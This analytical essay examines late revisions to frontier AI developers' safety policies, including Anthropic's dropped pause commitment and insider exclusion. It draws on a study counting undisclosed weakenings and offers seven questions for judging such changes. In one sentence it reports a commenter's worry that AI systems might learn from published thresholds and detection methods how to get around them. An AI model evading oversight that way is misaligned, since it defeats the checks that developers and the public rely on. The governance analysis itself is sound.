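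A developer is most tempted to loosen a rule shortly before it binds, and it may never learn enough to justify the change. More than nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky. If a developer near a threshold learns mainly that the question is difficult, it understands the rule little better than before, but the rule has become harder to keep.

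Karnofsky favors making changes early. Some readers wondered why Anthropic had not waited until the last moment, in case the more ambitious safeguards worked out. He replied that he wished the change had come much faster. He thought a last-minute change could send other developers a much worse signal, and that the last minute might come fairly soon.

The best-known defender of revising these policies does not defend revising them late. His view can still justify a late change if the tests themselves revealed the need for it, for instance by exposing a badly worded definition. It offers little support for the insider exclusion, which was not based on anything newly learned.

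### A promise

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. "That's not how commitments work," he wrote. He argued that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, a condition the policy never mentioned. Another commenter, aysja, had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, which people had relied on when choosing careers.

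This view fits how supporters first defended the policies. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that even preliminary policies reduced risk by creating urgency and by making a pause more likely if protections came too slowly. At least part of that benefit disappears if everyone knows the company will not pause.

Karnofsky reasonably objected that the promises had worked without being unbreakable. Anthropic built strong defenses against jailbreaks largely because everyone there knew that its leaders had publicly declared the goal. He did not believe that any frontier developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so he thought a company lost little by admitting this. In the comments, he also asked who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it, and he was surprised by how few people had offered specifics.

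A critic can reply that a company in this position should describe its policy accurately from the start. Habryka suggested that Anthropic could have called the policy an internal document, released for transparency, and said it was making no promises about how it would treat the policy later. That wording would probably have made it harder for Anthropic to recruit and reassure people.

A developer that would delay a launch by two weeks to keep a rule, but not by six months, has made a real but limited commitment, so the claim that such a commitment "was never one" goes too far. The developer misleads people only if it lets them expect it to accept a six-month delay. Treating policies as promises is therefore most useful for judging how the developer described the rule before changing it. It doesn't imply that the developer must keep a bad rule, and Habryka himself thought Anthropic was right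 to abandon the old policy.

### One company's share of the total risk

Anthropic defended dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. GovAI largely accepted this argument. Karnofsky added that if one company paused alone, its rivals could find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thought that the leading company can most credibly propose a joint slowdown, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over one.

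Google DeepMind has allowed similar reasoning. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety policies, reports that the September 2025 version of the company's framework lets it consider its risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. The previous version had no such provision.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the argument treats "cautious" and "incautious" as permanent traits, when developers earn these labels by what they do. A cautious company that speeds up to keep pace with a careless one becomes less cautious, and it matters less which of them is ahead. Every developer can also make the argument at once. Suppose four companies could each add a safeguard, and each correctly thinks that its own would achieve nothing while the other three go without. None adds it, although all four together could have prevented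 the harm.

Karnofsky responded to this kind of worry by saying he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than hold back too. For that reason, he said, today's situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. He declined to name the companies, which makes his claim hard to check.

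If he is right, this is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one for loosening rules that are easy to keep. Anthropic did not need its rivals' cooperation to tell readers that it had moved a deadline, and it did not cite rivals when it excluded insiders or rewrote CB-2. The argument also doesn't justify surprising people, because a developer can write an exception for rivals into its policy years ahead, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did.

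### A record that outsiders can check

On the last view, the content of a change matters less than whether outsiders can see it and argue about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. It also noted that a company might be improving its internal practices while simplifying its public documents, or doing the reverse. Without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is adapting a commitment or weakening it.

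Zhu traced individual commitments through eight revisions by six developers and found 392 changes that affected what a developer had to do. He then checked whether someone reading only the developer's own account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| What the developer's account contained | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
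| The general subject, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Developers did not fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. They omitted the two kinds of change at similar rates (33 and 30 percent), so most of the gap comes from changes they described only vaguely (37 percent of weakenings and 22 percent of strengthenings). Microsoft, for instance, cut its regular discussions of how to improve its framework from every six months to every twelve, and described this as "adjusting" the schedule.

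Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is a more serious example, because the company presented it as a strengthening. Zhu classified 17 of the 23 changes to existing commitments as weakenings and found that the announcement fully identified none of the 17. One threshold for AI research had used doubling the 2020–2024 pace as its example of substantial acceleration. The new version compares progress only with "historical rates," though the company described its definitions as "sharpened" in the announcement. xAI published no account of its four revisions. In the latest, from June 2026, it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general judgment about whether each risk is acceptable.

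These figures are approximate. Claude models, which are made by one of the developers in the study, did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu and the models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. Zhu also stresses that leaving a change out of a changelog is not evidence of motive, since the people who write it may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

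The best objection to this view is that seeing a change doesn't stop it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment openly and hasn't restored it, despite widespread criticism. Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* feared that openness could do harm, because AI systems might learn from published thresholds and detection methods how to get around them.

But a duty to explain can affect a decision before anyone outside hears of it. Karnofsky recalled that when Anthropic's staff considered changing the filters on its models, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the public report on its safeguards. He thought this discouraged, but didn't rule out, changes that would increase risk. Disclosing an amendment is also useful whichever of the other views is right, because outsiders can't judge whether it was a correction, a broken promise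 or a response to rivals if they don't know it happened.

### Seven questions about a late change

No single test follows from these four views, but they suggest questions that anyone judging a late amendment can ask:

1. Did the developer decide on the change before it knew the results for the next model?
2. Would it have made the change if no model had been waiting?
3. Does the change apply to the waiting model, or only to later ones?
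4. If the developer loosened a safeguard, did it strengthen another to make up for it?
5. Did it disclose every weakening before the change took effect?
6. Did someone without a stake in the release approve the change?
7. Can outsiders check the stated reason, and does it fit the reasons the developer gave before?

Each of them can give the wrong answer.

### Timing and the waiting model

A developer that changes a rule before it has any results can still be acting on a forecast. According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the capabilities behind CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the necessary protections by then without a pause or a comparable slowdown. Anthropic could therefore estimate, before testing any new model, how much the old rule would slow it down,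 so an evasion planned two years ahead would still pass the first question.

The second question comes closest to what people mean by evasion, but it is about something that did not happen. Old drafts, earlier public notices and remarks by people inside the company can help to answer it. Karnofsky made one such remark about the insider exclusion. Some people at Anthropic had believed that ASL-3 security was supposed to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access to the weights, which he thought was unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having." Others had understood that the standard did not cover such employees, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data.

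Karnofsky did not say that Anthropic changed the footnote because it was short of time, and the confusion he described is a decent reason to clarify it. But if a lack of time was also a reason, so was the upcoming model release, because the release was the deadline.

A pending launch can also prompt a legitimate correction. Suppose a developer's model appears to cross a danger threshold on a biology test, and staff then discover that the answer key is wrong. They checked the key only because the result threatened the launch, but fixing it is still the honest course.

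Outsiders can often answer the third question from the text and the release date. A developer that applies a looser rule only to later models gives up the most obvious benefit of changing the rule late. However, an amendment that doesn't affect the next model can do more damage than one written for it. The available evidence suggests that Anthropic could have released the model it had just finished without dropping its pause commitment. Dropping it removes the rule for later models, which will be more capable and therefore probably need it more.

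### Offsets and disclosure

It is hard to say how far Anthropic's Risk Reports and safety roadmap made up for the lost pause. GovAI notes that the information in the Risk Reports is broadly similar to what developers are already expected to provide under California's law and the EU code. To the extent that Anthropic would have had to produce this information anyway, it was not giving up anything new. But it would also be a mistake to demand a replacement when a developer deletes a useless test.

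The insider exclusion shows that disclosure is not enough to make a late change legitimate. Anthropic published the new wording, a redline and its reasons on the day the change took effect, but the change still reduced the protection the company had promised. Conversely, leaving a change out of a changelog can be harmless. OpenAI's second framework has a footnote stating that models derived from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and Zhu found that the framework's changelog did not mention this. The footnote probably makes no difference for a compressed copy of a weaker model, which is unlikely to gain dangerous abilities, but it matters more for a copy trained further on a risky subject.

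A developer can also disclose most of its changes and still omit an important one. Anthropic fully identified 26 of the 47 weakenings in its October 2024 revision, a higher rate than most developers managed, but it left out the later deadline for defining ASL-4. Zhu found another omission in the same revision. The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to pause whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. The new version promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk," with a pause in training as one of several fallbacks, and Anthropic did not announce that it had replaced the broader promise. The pause commitment that it openly gave up in 2026 was therefore already weaker than the one it had made in 2023.

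Redlines prevent this kind of omission. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, including those that excluded insiders and rewrote CB-2, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction, partly because a redline alone can leave readers unsure which way a commitment moved. When he traced version 3.1 in full, he found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic did not state the direction of two of them in anything it published.

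### Approval and reasons

Someone with nothing to gain from a release is better placed to judge a late amendment than the people who want to launch. Such a person may be hard to find. In discussing outside reviews of Risk Reports, Karnofsky said that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. He also thought government agencies would be reluctant to comment publicly on one company's practices.

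Even an independent approver might answer a different question from the one the public cares about. If Anthropic had asked Habryka in January 2026 whether to abandon its old policy, he would probably have said yes. His approval would have shown that a harsh critic thought the rule was unworkable, but it would not have made up for the trust people had placed in the promise.

A reason that outsiders cannot check may still be true, especially in biology, where publishing the evidence could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company's explanations agree, but they can misread a disagreement. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the three problems that made its old policy unworkable. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the revision, which he thought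 was mainly about fixing design flaws. A suspicious reader could conclude that the company was looking for an excuse. Karnofsky explained that people at Anthropic had understood the original policy's goals differently and so gave different accounts of what had changed. He believed both accounts were honest.

Readers questioned Karnofsky's consistency in the comments. One quoted his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, in which developers promise to delay a model if they need to. Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the paper, which suggests that a company could reserve the right to abandon its commitments if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been clear about this, but complained that other employees had told him something different and that a policy that depended on rivals should have been presented that way.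 A company can therefore be inconsistent even when the person who explains the change has not been.

### The six changes compared

The table applies the seven questions to the main cases. "Not known" means the public record does not settle the answer. The counts of weakenings come from Zhu and include commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.

| Question | Insider exclusion (May 2025) | ASL-4 promise (Oct 2024 and Mar 2025) | Pause commitment (Feb 2026) | CB-2 rewording (May 2026) | OpenAI version 2 (Apr 2025) | OpenAI's 2026 rewrite (unpublished) |
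|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decided before the results? | Not known | Not known | Planned long before Opus 4.6; not known for Mythos Preview | Not known | Planned by February 2025; details not known | Probably not, since it followed Astra's tests |
| 2. Made with no model waiting? | Doubtful | Probably in October; not known for March | Probably | Not known | Probably | Not known |
| 3. Applies to the waiting model? | Yes | Yes, to Opus 4 | To all later models; not known if Mythos Preview was waiting | Yes | Yes, for the testing rules | Not to Astra's release; not known for later models |
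| 4. Offset by another safeguard? | No | Partly, by a promise to review thresholds | Yes, by public reports and goals | Partly, since less destructive weapons now count | Partly, by other tighter rules | Not known |
| 5. Every weakening disclosed in time? | Yes, on the day | No in October; yes in March | No; the main one, but only 13 of 56 in full | Yes, but as a "clarification" | No; 11 of 30 in full | Not known |
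| 6. Approved by someone without a stake? | No; the Trust could only advise | No; the Trust could only advise | No; the Trust could only advise | No; the Trust could only advise | No; OpenAI's leaders decided | Not known |
| 7. Reason checkable and consistent? | Partly; it fits poorly with keeping the protection against criminals | Partly; it does not explain the lost lead time | Partly; people dispute whether it fits earlier statements | Partly; it fits earlier judgments, but the evidence is mostly secret | Partly; no reason for some weakenings | Fits the July break-in, but there is no text to check |

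The answers should not be added up, because some questions matter more than others, depending on the case. Dropping the pause does better than the insider exclusion on planning and offsets, but Anthropic gave up far more by doing it. The insider exclusion is among the best disclosed of the six cases, but it needs the most justification, because it covered a model eight days from release and Anthropic offered nothing in return.

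Most of the missing answers are to the first two questions, which bear most directly on motive. Only the developer can supply the dated test results and drafts that would settle them, so outsiders must rely on the questions that an honest developer could answer with little effort. Listing every change that weakens the policy and reporting how the waiting model would have fared under the old wording would each take a few days at most. Skipping these steps doesn't prove that a developer is evading a commitment, but it does pass up an easy way to show good faith.

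OpenAI could still publish the rewritten policy before it finishes testing the next model that the Critical rules would cover, and list each commitment it has weakened. It could also ask an outside body to confirm that the new safeguards are at least as strong as those OpenAI used for Astra.
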